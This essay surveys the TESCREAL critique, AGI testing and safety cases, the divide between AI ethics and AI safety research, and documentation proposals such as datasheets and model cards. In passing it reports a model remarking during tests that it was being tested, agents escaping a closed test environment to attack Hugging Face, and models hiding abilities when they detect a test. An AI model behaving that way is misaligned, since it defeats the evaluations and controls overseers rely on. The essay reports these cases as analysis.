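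Torres argues in *TESCREAL*, a later encyclopedia entry, that the framework's great merit is that it deals with the "root causes" of the AGI race. If belief in the seven ideologies were still the main cause, the race should depend on the believers' money. But Bankman-Fried's bankrupt companies sold their Anthropic shares in 2024, the same year Amazon raised its investment in the company to $8 billion. DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, is also pursuing AGI. The ideologies explain how the race began better than why it continues.

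### Do these people belong together?

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the TESCREAL beliefs as if they held them all. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, for example, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays it is responsible for the deaths of people it could have saved. The essay appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, but Brennan grants that the term can explain to an outsider the assumptions these two men share. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both think that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange and that descendants of humanity should spread across the stars.

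People grouped under the acronym make the same objection. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist but was apparently great friends with them. James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, and the researcher Eli Sennesh call the acronym a conspiracy theory that bundles together mutually exclusive ideas. They made their case against it again in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), where they argued for a left-wing futurism.

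Gebru replies that she and Torres combined the movements because their members go to the same conferences and join one another's groups. Torres, whom DAIR quotes, says that the accelerationists' and effective altruists' visions of the future are "more or less identical". Globaia adds that many AI researchers know nothing of these ideologies, and that the paper is about the people who set the goals and fund the work. This narrower claim is easier to defend. But a legislator can't tell from a shared dream of space colonies whether someone wants AI companies regulated, subsidised or closed. The label can also fit an individual badly, as it does Peter Singer. Torres cites his 1985 book on ending the lives of some severely disabled infants as evidence of the bundle's attitudes, yet Singer has since adopted Torres's warning about longtermism.

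Torres also worries about what these people might do. Torres left longtermism partly because of reading about utopian movements that had turned violent because their members thought a perfect future justified any means. Torres's evidence includes Yudkowsky's argument that torturing one person for 50 years is better than letting an unimaginably large number of people each get a speck in the eye. Brennan answers that moral philosophers have always used repugnant examples, and that Torres has found little evidence of anyone acting on these. Brennan admits, however, that rationalists and effective altruists are unusually willing to act on philosophical conclusions and have trouble saying on what principle they stop, or "get off the crazy train", as they call it. So far they have mostly stopped in time, but the lack of a principle is a reasonable worry about people who advise governments.

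### The people who want to stop AGI

Torres's encyclopedia entry says the TESCREAL view is that humanity must build AGI as quickly as possible while making sure that its builders can control it. This describes some company founders well, but Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to forbid building AGI. Gebru answers that utopia and apocalypse are "two sides of the same coin", because people who warn of disaster then build AGI themselves to prevent it. Her example is Musk, who signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause and, she says, announced xAI the next day. He had in fact registered the company about two weeks before the letter appeared, which strengthens her example.

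Musk's behaviour isn't evidence about campaigners who have never started an AI company. Torres can say that Yudkowsky still hopes for a posthuman future one day, but Yudkowsky wants superintelligence banned now, so he isn't driving this decade's AI race, whatever part he played in starting it.

Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of modern machine learning, fit the theory even less well. Gebru accepts that neither belonged to the bundle. She connects Hinton's warnings to his former student Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Bengio's to conversations with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. She also wonders whether some scientists want to feel important. Perhaps some do, but that doesn't address the reasons they give for their warnings.

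### Why a system for everything is hard to test

The engineering argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Engineers work from a specification, which states what a product must do, in what conditions and how often it may fail. They validate the specification by checking that it describes what people need, and verify the product by checking that it meets the specification. For a new airliner, they calculate the greatest load the wings should meet in service, then test whether a wing can carry one and a half times that load for three seconds. In a 2006 test, an Airbus A380 wing broke at about 1.45 times the load, and Airbus had to strengthen it. The result was easy to interpret because the engineers knew how heavy the aircraft would be and how pilots would fly it.

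Gebru and Torres argue that a machine meant to do any task in any circumstances has no defined conditions to test it against. People trying to build one don't agree on what it would be. Goertzel and his co-editor wanted a program with its own "thoughts, worries, feelings", while the entrepreneur Peter Voss wanted one that matches a well-educated person's cognitive abilities. Gebru and Torres give the example of Galactica, Meta's short-lived science model, which users pushed into writing nonsense on subjects from antisemitism to eating crushed glass.

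Some simple statistics make the argument more precise. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be one in a thousand. At that rate, a service that answers a billion requests a day would fail a million times daily. More tests would lower the highest plausible rate, but this estimate only holds if the tests are a random sample of real use. A tester can collect such a sample for a program that translates railway announcements, but nobody knows what people will ask next month of a chatbot they use as a lawyer, programmer and confidant.

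Still, safety testing is difficult because a system is general, not because AGI is undefined. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says that AGI is too ill-defined to be "rigorously evaluated scientifically". IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* explains that people can't agree on which tasks should count or which humans should set the standard. But a tester can find out whether a particular program gives useful help with a nerve agent without settling those questions.

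### Testing for what it must not do

Safety researchers have tried to get around the missing specification by listing what a model must not be able to do. According to *Declare and Justify* (2024), developers running these capability evaluations identify ways a model could cause serious harm, choose easier or safer stand-in tasks, and try hard to get the model to do them. If it succeeds, they hold back the release or stop training until they have dealt with the risk. If it fails, they assume it probably lacks the dangerous ability. That assumption is unproven, because a better prompt or tool might have brought the ability out, so the evaluations are much better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe.

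Supporters of this work admit this. Open Philanthropy says that capability evaluations are not on track to play the role governments and companies expect. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) calls the current state of the field "dangerously flawed", although it says good evaluation is necessary for safety.

Engineers in other industries also have to test things they can't safely try out. *Testbed evals* gives the example of rockets, which engineers expose to the pressure and temperature of space in special chambers before launch. It adds that in most industries unsafe systems aren't trying to look safe. One exception was Volkswagen, which was caught in 2015 selling cars whose software recognised emissions tests and cut the fumes only while they lasted. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but with AI the problem can arise without anyone intending it. Anthropic reported in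 2025 that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during tests that the situation looked like a test. When a model suspects it is being tested, a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain began requiring them from offshore oil operators after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Researchers at Google DeepMind think developers could write them for AGI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends combining better training with monitoring and limits on access, which could prevent harm even if the model has the wrong goals. For example, a company might let a model edit the code of one website, with no internet access, while a second program blocks suspicious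 actions. The company would then only have to show that these barriers hold against anything the model might try, not predict everything it could do.

This is a good reply to the claim that general models can't be tested at all. It also concedes much of what Gebru and Torres want, because the company has turned a general model into something close to a well-scoped system. But companies mostly sell models as general-purpose assistants with access to email, files and the web, and each new permission weakens the safety case. OpenAI's test environment was also supposed to be closed, but its agents got out and attacked Hugging Face.

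Official safety researchers now use much of the same vocabulary. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has separate sections on defining a system's purpose and on checking whether it works as specified. Its companion report on AI agents begins with "least privilege", the principle of giving an agent only the access its task requires.

Researchers who worry about extinction disagree over how far this approach can go. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who counts himself among them, wrote in 2021 that their wholesale rejection of other fields' safety practices was one of the dumbest mistakes clever people had ever made. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, a reply by a full-time safety researcher, gives the example of telling an AGI to found and run a company as Jeff Bezos did, when nobody could specify in advance what it should do each day. A commenter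 answered that car engineers don't give up on safe brakes because they can't control everything that cars do to society. The comparison works for a model's components and security, but an AGI running a company would also make plans, which brakes don't do. The safety researcher shares Gebru and Torres's premise about the most ambitious kind of AGI, and that premise doesn't depend on the history of eugenics.

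### AGI as a research goal

Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues make a broader case in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). They argue that the goal has caused controversy in the field instead of uniting it, because researchers disagree about what AGI is and what risks it carries. One trap they describe is the "goal lottery", in which a goal wins because it suits investors or circumstances rather than on its merits. Another is "generality debt", which builds up when researchers put off hard decisions about what a system is for and whom it should serve, on the grounds that it will be general anyway. They want researchers to set more specific goals, accept that the field can have several at once, and let more people help choose them.

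Their argument avoids the weakest parts of the TESCREAL paper, since it doesn't require AGI's supporters to share an ideology or intellectual origins. Its difficulty is that a vague ambition can organise useful work. The pursuit of generality has produced programs that write code, translate and prove theorems, which few people would have predicted from a list of specific goals. A company pursuing AGI can also set precise goals. DeepMind, founded to build AGI, made AlphaFold to predict the shapes of proteins, and outside scientists checked its predictions against structures they had not yet published. That test, however, didn't require a definition of AGI.

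## How do AI ethics and AI safety researchers relate?

Gebru and Torres place people who want AGI banned in the same movement as people building it. Since 2023, campaigners against superintelligence have repeatedly asked governments to restrain AI companies. Gebru and Bender also want these companies restrained, but they have not joined any of the major appeals and have publicly attacked several.

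### Letters, statements and a bill

The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 is best known for proposing a six-month pause. Its signatories, eventually more than 30,000 people including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, also wanted a regulator, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm caused by AI and public money for safety research. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots" as evidence of the danger. The paper's authors replied that they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations and had proposed some themselves. They also asked for laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs. They disagreed more with the letter's account of the danger, and objected to its talk of "powerful digital minds", which they considered imaginary.

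In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It did not commit signatories to any action, so Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei could sign it alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. A critic could reasonably be suspicious of the three executives' signatures, since they were free to slow their own companies. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that society could deal with several risks at once and that ignoring present harms would be reckless.

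Other signatories were less tactful. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) quotes two answers from that year. Asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter". Hinton, asked about the risks that Gebru had raised, called the replacement of humans by digital intelligence "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". An ethics researcher reading these answers would hardly have expected to be treated as an equal partner.

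The Future of Life Institute tried a broader appeal in October 2025 with a letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories ranged from Hinton to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. Their stated worries included the loss of jobs, civil liberties and dignity, as well as extinction. Bender and Hanna listed the letter under the month's "AI Hell" in the notes to an episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, just below an item headed "A new form of eugenics".

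"Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026) came from inside the industry. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development. They did not yet ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". The signatories worried that AI systems might start designing their successors faster than anyone could control, and that a company slowing down alone would lose ground to less careful rivals.

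In their September essay, Gebru and Bender call the sense of speed and urgency an illusion that technology companies spread to mislead officials and the public. They advise officials to take their time and consult independent experts. Both groups want governments to have more time, but the company staff think this requires new tools, while Gebru and Bender think governments can simply refuse to be rushed.

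The Sanders–Casar bill brought the disagreement into Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026 that they would seek a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligent AI, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, and direct the United States to seek agreements preventing superintelligence worldwide. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

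Gebru and Bender call the bill well-meant but misguided, and cite it as a case where the companies' manufactured urgency worked. They object to the word "superintelligence", as they do to "rogue models", because it shifts responsibility from the companies to their products. They add that the industry has borrowed the distraction claim and reversed it, describing protests against data centres as a distraction from regulating future superhuman machines. In their view, this treats a fictional machine god as more important than the asthma and electricity bills of people living near the data centres.

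That last complaint is hard to make against Sanders. In December 2025 he demanded a moratorium on new data centres to give "democracy a chance to catch up" (The Nation, 2026), and in March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to impose one. Bender and Hanna had still lost patience with him by May, when he hosted a panel on existential risk that included Tegmark. The notes to *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026) describe his "descent into doomerism".

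Their objection works better against the ban than against the pause. Courts would struggle to enforce a ban on something nobody can define. But a pause until a regulator has written rules would bind existing companies and slow demand for data centres, whatever anyone believes about superintelligence. A law that forbids companies from building something also makes them responsible for it, which is what Gebru and Bender say they want.

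Gebru and Bender also distrust the AI developers whose warnings Sanders cites, whom they see as having the most to gain from looking powerful. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Common Dreams quoted the senator as saying that "the very people building this technology admit" it could threaten humanity's future. Leigh Phillips's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), published in Jacobin, responds to Gebru and Bender from the left and defends Sanders against the charge of criti-hype. Phillips wants organised labour and state regulation to confront AI's dangers together, without treating the whistleblowers as tech bros. On the rationalist forum LessWrong, the weekly post *AI 185 preference cascade* expressed surprise that "it is not so crazy to think such a thing might pass". The bill had brought together a contributor to a socialist magazine and a forum that Gebru and Torres place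 in the TESCREAL bundle.

### Do the researchers really keep apart?

Three studies have measured the distance between the fields, and in each the result depends partly on how the researchers defined them.

Roytburg and Miller found about as many ethics papers as safety papers at 12 AI conferences, and also mapped which researchers wrote papers together. They sorted papers using lists of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. They assigned authors purely to one field if their papers matched only that field's list, and classed the rest as mixed. They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers stayed within one field, and they call this a schism.

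Roytburg and Miller's figure of 83.1 per cent for links within a field seems to leave out mixed authors, who made up 51 per cent of the 4,564 researchers. They also report that 73.5 per cent of a safety author's links, and 68.2 per cent of an ethics author's, were with colleagues in the same field. For every link between the fields, that makes about 2.8 links within safety and 2.1 within ethics. So 4.9 of every 5.9 links stay inside a field, which gives the published 83.1 per cent without counting any mixed author. The preference is real, because authors who chose partners at random from the two pure groups would have stayed within their field only about half the time. But it was measured among specialists, and the keyword lists make it easy to be classed as mixed, since "validation" counts as a safety term and "transparency" as an ethics term.

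Roytburg and Miller's other evidence is weaker than they suggest. Chains of up to five co-author steps connected 16.9 per cent of the pairs with one safety and one ethics author, compared with 21.5 per cent when they shuffled the labels at random. But these chains connected only 15.0 per cent of the pairs of two ethics authors, so ethics researchers were connected slightly less often to one another than to safety researchers. Roytburg and Miller also warn that the best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest routes between the fields. The figure was 86.4 per cent with shuffled labels, so most of this dependence on a few authors comes from the structure of the network and would exist without any split between the fields.

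In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined the content of 3,555 papers dated up to July 2025, 1,775 from the two main ethics conferences and 1,780 on safety. The safety papers came from an earlier survey and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They used a language model to score each paper on how directly it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two, and 95.4 per cent scored low on both.

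Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call these papers disengaged and describe disengagement as a "deliberate refusal" to discuss the tensions. But their scores measure only whether a paper discusses the tensions, not why. Someone who writes about a fairer way to assess loan applications may have nothing against AI safety and no reason to mention it. A paper that cites the other field in passing also counts as disengaged.

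Of the remaining 163 papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh put 72 under "compartmentalized coexistence", because they place the two sets of concerns side by side without discussing how they conflict. Another 59 work on a shared problem ("critical bridging"), and 32 reject the other field's approach. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's approach, though only 26 of the 1,775 ethics papers did so. Safety papers were nearly twice as likely to do some bridging, at 2.1 per cent against 1.2. The sizes of these small groups also depend on judgement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 of the model's scores and at first agreed with them only moderately. They revised some of their own scores after reading the model's reasons, so the better final agreement is not fully independent.

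The two fields engage with each other mainly on questions of values. About a third of both the bridging and the hostile papers deal with moral reasoning in AI systems, compared with a tenth of the silent ones. A bridging paper might use a safety technique for training models on human preferences and ask whose preferences to use, while a hostile paper might deny that a company can combine conflicting values into one target. None of the 59 bridging papers works on making models robust against attack, the subject of a fifth of the silent papers.

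Silva and Oduro examined whether research about race falls under AI ethics or AI safety. They used language models to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and confirmed 4,226 as ethics papers and 2,182 as safety papers. Safety papers grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of all papers and overtook ethics papers in 2025. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities.

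They acknowledge that their definitions produce part of this result. They defined safety narrowly, as work on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk, because companies' own safety frameworks use that definition. They classified papers on social bias in language models as ethics unless the paper treated bias mainly as a safety problem. Roytburg and Miller's "Mind the Gap!" uses a much broader safety category. Of the papers it classified as ethics, 81 per cent stayed in ethics under the narrower definition of safety, but only 27 per cent of its safety papers stayed in safety.

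Silva and Oduro therefore added evidence that depends less on the sorting. Of 254 papers that focus on race, 139 appeared at three ethics conferences that publish only 2.5 per cent of all the papers. Only 3 of the 254 describe racial harm in the vocabulary of safety, even though some of the harm comes from safety measures, such as filters for toxic language that work badly for speakers of African American English. Engineers who build such filters would want to know this, but the research appears at conferences that publish few safety papers.

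The absence of race from most safety papers is weaker evidence, because about a third of them study the internal workings of models, and many of those have no reason to discuss any group of people. The strongest evidence is that none of the 91 papers that test models for harmful or untrustworthy behaviour makes race a substantial topic, even though that category is defined to include biased output.

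Silva and Oduro explain the pattern through the Jamaican writer Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats the white, bourgeois man as if he were all of humanity. In their view, whether a harm counts as a catastrophe or a mere bias depends on who is harmed. Their counts can't establish that motive, since a safety researcher might leave bias to colleagues who know more about it. They point out that, as a practical consequence, most companies' frameworks have no threshold at which discrimination would trigger safeguards. The exceptions they name are NVIDIA's and Cohere's.

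Their figures also don't support the critics' picture of a field obsessed with extinction. Only 28 safety papers, or 1.3 per cent, are mainly about biological weapons, deception by models, tests for dangerous abilities or ways to control an untrustworthy system. The count leaves out preprints and company reports, where much of that work appears. At the conferences, researchers in the two fields differ most in what they accept as evidence.

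| Method or evidence in the paper | Safety (per cent) | Ethics (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated scores | 93.8 | 68.5 |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6 | 2.2 |
| Attacks on a model | 21.4 | 3.5 |
| Studies of people | 1.1 | 10.5 |
| Systems in actual use | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Audits | 0.4 | 4.9 |

In *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis from Sydney, Johnson (2026) argues that benchmarks which treat a model as an isolated predictor hide how people and institutions shape its behaviour. On that view, a safety researcher's benchmark score and an ethics researcher's interviews describe different things, even when both concern the same chatbot.

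### Proposals for joining the two

Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made an early case for cooperation in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. They argued against dividing researchers into near-term and long-term camps because the problems are connected. The rules and habits a society develops for today's systems will influence how it governs stronger ones, and work on explaining or verifying a program's decisions may help with both kinds of problem. The argument is sensible in general but harder for a funder to apply, because it doesn't specify which near-term problems will also matter for stronger systems.

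In July 2023 Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office when it drafted a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", argued in *Science* that safety depends on the institutions and people around a system as much as on its code, so engineers cannot define it alone. A model that reliably does what its developer intends may still harm people if the developer's intentions are bad, or if nobody else can object to them. This argument puts the critics' point about power in terms that safety researchers can use, instead of asking the two camps to share a list of problems. Accepting it would require safety organisations to give outsiders some authority over what counts as safe.

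Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh take a more conciliatory position in "AI Safety for Everyone" (2025). They reviewed several hundred mostly peer-reviewed safety papers and found that much of the work deals with practical faults in current systems, such as models that fail on unfamiliar inputs. They concluded that presenting AI safety as a project about extinction drives away people who would otherwise support it. Silva and Oduro later also found that only a small share of safety papers deal with catastrophe. But they found that only about one in nine mentions any harm to people or social groups, so a practical focus doesn't bring safety research closer to the people a system affects.

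In a 2025 paper in *Philosophical Studies*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh adds a second scenario to the idea of existential risk from AI. In the usual scenario, which she calls decisive, a very powerful system escapes control or someone misuses it, and one sudden event destroys humanity or leaves it permanently helpless. In the accumulative scenario, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance, insecure software, economic disruption and rights violations build up and reinforce one another. They weaken the institutions that help a society recover, until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

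This could happen without any single disaster caused by AI. Suppose, for example, that one severe crisis occurs each decade, and that the chance of it causing an irreversible collapse is now one in a thousand. If the chance stays the same, the total risk over seven decades is about 0.7 per cent. If declining trust and weaker institutions double the chance every decade, it reaches 6.4 per cent in the seventh decade, and the total risk is about 12 per cent.

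The accumulative view gives people who worry about extinction a reason to care about wrongful arrests and fake videos, without requiring a belief in superintelligence. But the 12 per cent comes entirely from the assumed doubling. Harms also prompt corrections. Companies fixed much of the bias that "Gender Shades" exposed, and the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. To support the accumulative view, researchers would need evidence that harm builds up faster than it is corrected, and nobody has measured that over several decades. Gradual harm also leaves more time to respond, so a longtermist could accept the whole account and still give priority to preventing a sudden catastrophe.

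Critics may also object morally to the view that a false arrest matters partly because it contributes to the end of civilisation. The person arrested has been wronged even if civilisation will be fine.

### What should an outside auditor look for?

Outside auditing is a good test of whether the two fields can cooperate, because people in both distrust companies that evaluate their own systems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that researchers in both fields question what evaluations can establish. Ethics researchers object that many benchmarks never define what they measure, and safety researchers object that tools for reading a model's internal state may detect something other than what researchers think.

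The two fields also need much of the same access to AI systems and their documentation. In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues, many of them safety researchers, argued at the ethics conference FAccT that auditors who can only send questions to a model and read its answers will miss too much. They wanted auditors to be able to examine the model's internals and see documents about its training data and development. The second request closely resembles one in "Stochastic Parrots" three years earlier. The same disclosure law could give researchers in both fields these documents.

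Auditing is also the topic on which safety papers come closest to the critics' concerns. Silva and Oduro found that 46 per cent of safety papers on auditing and outside evaluation mention harm to people, compared with 11 per cent of safety papers overall. However, only 13 safety papers covered auditing and outside evaluation, compared with 178 ethics papers on auditing.

Safety auditors and ethics auditors examine different things. If a company sold a language model to a welfare office, a safety auditor would test the model before release, for instance to find out whether it can break into computers or hides its abilities when it detects signs of a test. An ethics auditor would go to the welfare office, compare decisions across groups of claimants, and check whether anyone can appeal. The safety auditor could pass a model that helps officials refuse disabled people money they are owed, and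 the ethics auditor could approve the office's system without discovering that the same model attacks other companies' servers when given internet access.

Ethics and safety researchers also disagree about secrecy. Buolamwini and Gebru named the companies they tested, and publicity was part of their method. A safety auditor who finds that a model gives good advice on making a nerve agent has a reason not to publish the details. Auditors also usually need a company's permission to test an unreleased model, which lets the company influence what the public hears. One compromise is to publish the conclusion and withhold the dangerous details, but someone other than the company has to decide which details are dangerous.

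The remedies differ too. Safety auditors mostly want the power to delay or stop a release, while ethics auditors want a bad product withdrawn and its victims compensated. One regulator could enforce both demands, but most papers that try to connect the fields don't discuss public oversight, such as audits and incident reports. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 13 of the 38 bridging papers from the safety side discuss it, but only 1 of the 21 from the ethics side does, compared with 7 of the 26 ethics papers that reject the safety approach. The numbers are small, but within AI ethics, the people who want strong oversight of companies seem to be mostly different from those who want to work with safety researchers.

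### Why the critics would rather stay apart

The critics distrust people in AI safety partly because of their conduct. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* says that those most vocal about existential risk "have done as much to prop up and speed along industry development" as anyone. The charge is fair to the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic, but not to researchers who test the companies' models from outside or to campaigners who want the companies shut down. But if the critics merged with "AI safety", they would be joining all of these people.

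Money makes cooperation between the two fields unequal, because an ethics researcher who joins a large safety programme will probably work under someone else's definition of harm. Silva and Oduro worry that readers will take their findings as an argument for "absorbing race research into safety on safety's existing terms". A laboratory could then add a racial bias score to its tests and announce that it had covered ethics, without having to consider whether it should sell the system to the police. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who favour cooperation, admit that people may use the other field's concerns as "rhetorical cover" while changing nothing. They also leave funding out of their study, though they say it may be a main cause of the hostility between the fields. Kasirzadeh holds posts at both Google DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon University, and ties of this kind make the critics wary of invitations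 to cooperate.

Some ethics researchers also think that open disagreement with safety researchers is useful. Raji and colleagues complain that debates on AI take for granted that the systems work. Their complaint applies to safety research too, since fears of losing control assume a competence that many products lack. A joint project built on that assumption would have no place for someone who wants to question it. Agents like those that attacked Hugging Face have made the complaint less convincing for the strongest models, but police forces and welfare offices still buy much weaker software.

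Roytburg and Miller describe a common objection from safety researchers that demands for justice or inclusion are too vague for an engineer to build into a model. This is true of some recommendations, but an ethics researcher can answer that not every remedy belongs in the model. For example, Detroit's rule against seeking a warrant based only on a facial recognition match and a line-up is specific, and it required no work from engineers.

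AI ethics and AI safety researchers can support the same laws without merging their fields. Both would benefit from liability for damage, protection for whistle-blowers and access for outside auditors, and legislators can pass such measures without a shared theory of AI. Sanders has put a moratorium on data centres and a ban on superintelligence in separate bills, so Gebru and Bender can support the first while continuing to oppose the second.

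## What research do the critics want instead?

Gebru and Mitchell were working on an alternative before they lost their jobs at Google. In 2018 each led a proposal for a short document listing the suitable uses of a dataset or a model. The critics have since argued for small tools that do one job, set up a research institute with its own rules, and made demands of companies.

### Datasheets and model cards

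Manufacturers of electronic components, even capacitors that cost a few cents, publish datasheets with test results and operating limits. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues asked people who create datasets to do the same. Their more than fifty questions cover why the dataset was made, what it contains, how the data was collected and labelled, what others should and shouldn't use it for, and who distributes and maintains it. Creators would also state how they paid the people who gathered the data, and whether the people in the data knew about it, agreed to it and could later withdraw their consent.

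Gebru and colleagues tried out the questions by filling in a datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of news photographs that researchers had used since 2007 to test face-matching programs. The table gives shortened versions of some of their answers.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is it for? | Testing whether a program can tell if two pictures show the same person |
| Who paid for it? | The US National Science Foundation |
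| What does it contain? | 13,233 pictures of 5,749 people |
| Who is in it? | 77.5% men, 83.5% white people, 1.6% people aged 20 or under |
| Where did the names come from? | News captions, some of which may be wrong |
| Did the people consent? | No |
| Did anyone review the ethics? | Unknown |

They chose this dataset largely because its creators had documented it so well, but still had to write "unknown" several times. The figures on sex, race and age came from a paper that other researchers published seven years after the photographs.

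Companies influenced the final list of questions. Gebru and colleagues tested a draft with product teams at two large American technology firms. The teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions, which were in their own section, so the researchers spread them through the document. On lawyers' advice, they also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for the relevant facts instead. These changes were sensible, but a voluntary form is limited to questions that people are willing to answer.

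*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a similar document of one or two pages for trained models. Its nine sections cover model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, the measures used, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations and caveats. The paper recommends that developers report results separately for each relevant group and for combinations such as older men, as "Gender Shades" did.

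"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes a sample card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. The card recommends the program for fun, such as drawing cartoon smiles on pictures, or for describing photographs to blind people, and rules out using it to detect emotions. When the program decided that an older man was smiling, it was wrong much more often than with other groups. The card gives no results by skin type because the photographs had no such labels. With this information, the maker of a party app could decide that the program is good enough, while an employer who wanted to score job applicants' friendliness on video would see that it is unsuitable.

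Mitchell and colleagues let developers withhold details of proprietary training data. They also admit that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its writer.

### What developers disclose

Both proposals have more than 2,000 citations, according to *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025), and Hugging Face adopted model cards for the models it hosts. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues examined all 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. Only 42.8 per cent had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads. Of the 32,111 cards, 74.3 per cent had a section on training, 17.4 per cent on limitations, 15.4 per cent on evaluation and 2 per cent on environmental impact. Developers mostly described how they had built a model and left out what it does badly, which is what the critics most wanted to know. Of the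 hundred most popular models, 39 per cent covered limitations and 47 per cent covered evaluation.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether cards affect downloads. One of them spent about 40 minutes per model writing detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and the team compared these models' downloads with those of 92 similar models. Downloads of the 16 models in one batch rose by 29 per cent, while the other 26 did no better than the comparison group. They suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the larger batch, but the holiday fell within the three weeks they measured for both batches. In any case, downloads don't measure whether a card stops anyone from misusing a model.

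Writing these documents takes time, so people look for short cuts. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) provides full datasheets for three well-known datasets but uses a new, shorter form for the rest, because full datasheets for them all would have taken too much work. Software had produced about 85 per cent of the environmental sections that Liang and colleagues found. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) goes further by having a language model write the card. Automation works well for a number such as energy use. But Gebru and colleagues opposed automating datasheets because they wanted the questions to make creators reflect, and perhaps change what they were collecting.

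The largest developers disclose less than they used to, judging by the fall in their average score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Meta's score fell 29 points in a year and Mistral's fell 37. Some of the fall in the average may come from the scoring, because the team rewrote many questions after 2024 and assessed several secretive companies for the first time. But some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, for example, no longer discloses the computing, energy and emissions behind its models. Companies are most secretive about training data, computing and how people use their products. IBM's score shows that a business can survive disclosing such information, though IBM sells mainly to other companies, which can insist on disclosure before they buy.

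### Tools that do one job

In *Frugal AI* (2026), Gebru argues that engineers should build specific tools for specific contexts. She points out that nobody designs one vehicle to carry either a single passenger or a helicopter, on both land and sea. A hospital that wants help with scans should collect the right images and train a program to find tumours, not buy a product marketed as a superhuman doctor. She doesn't want a cheaper ChatGPT either. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its model, she thought scarcity had made its engineers inventive, but regretted that they had built another large language model.

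Speech recognition is her main example, because the task is clear. OpenAI's Whisper model, which transcribes and translates dozens of languages, sometimes adds sentences that nobody said, and doctors use it for patients' notes. In 2024 Allison Koenecke and colleagues found invented phrases in about 1 per cent of Whisper's transcripts. They found nothing comparable when they ran the same recordings through rival companies' services.

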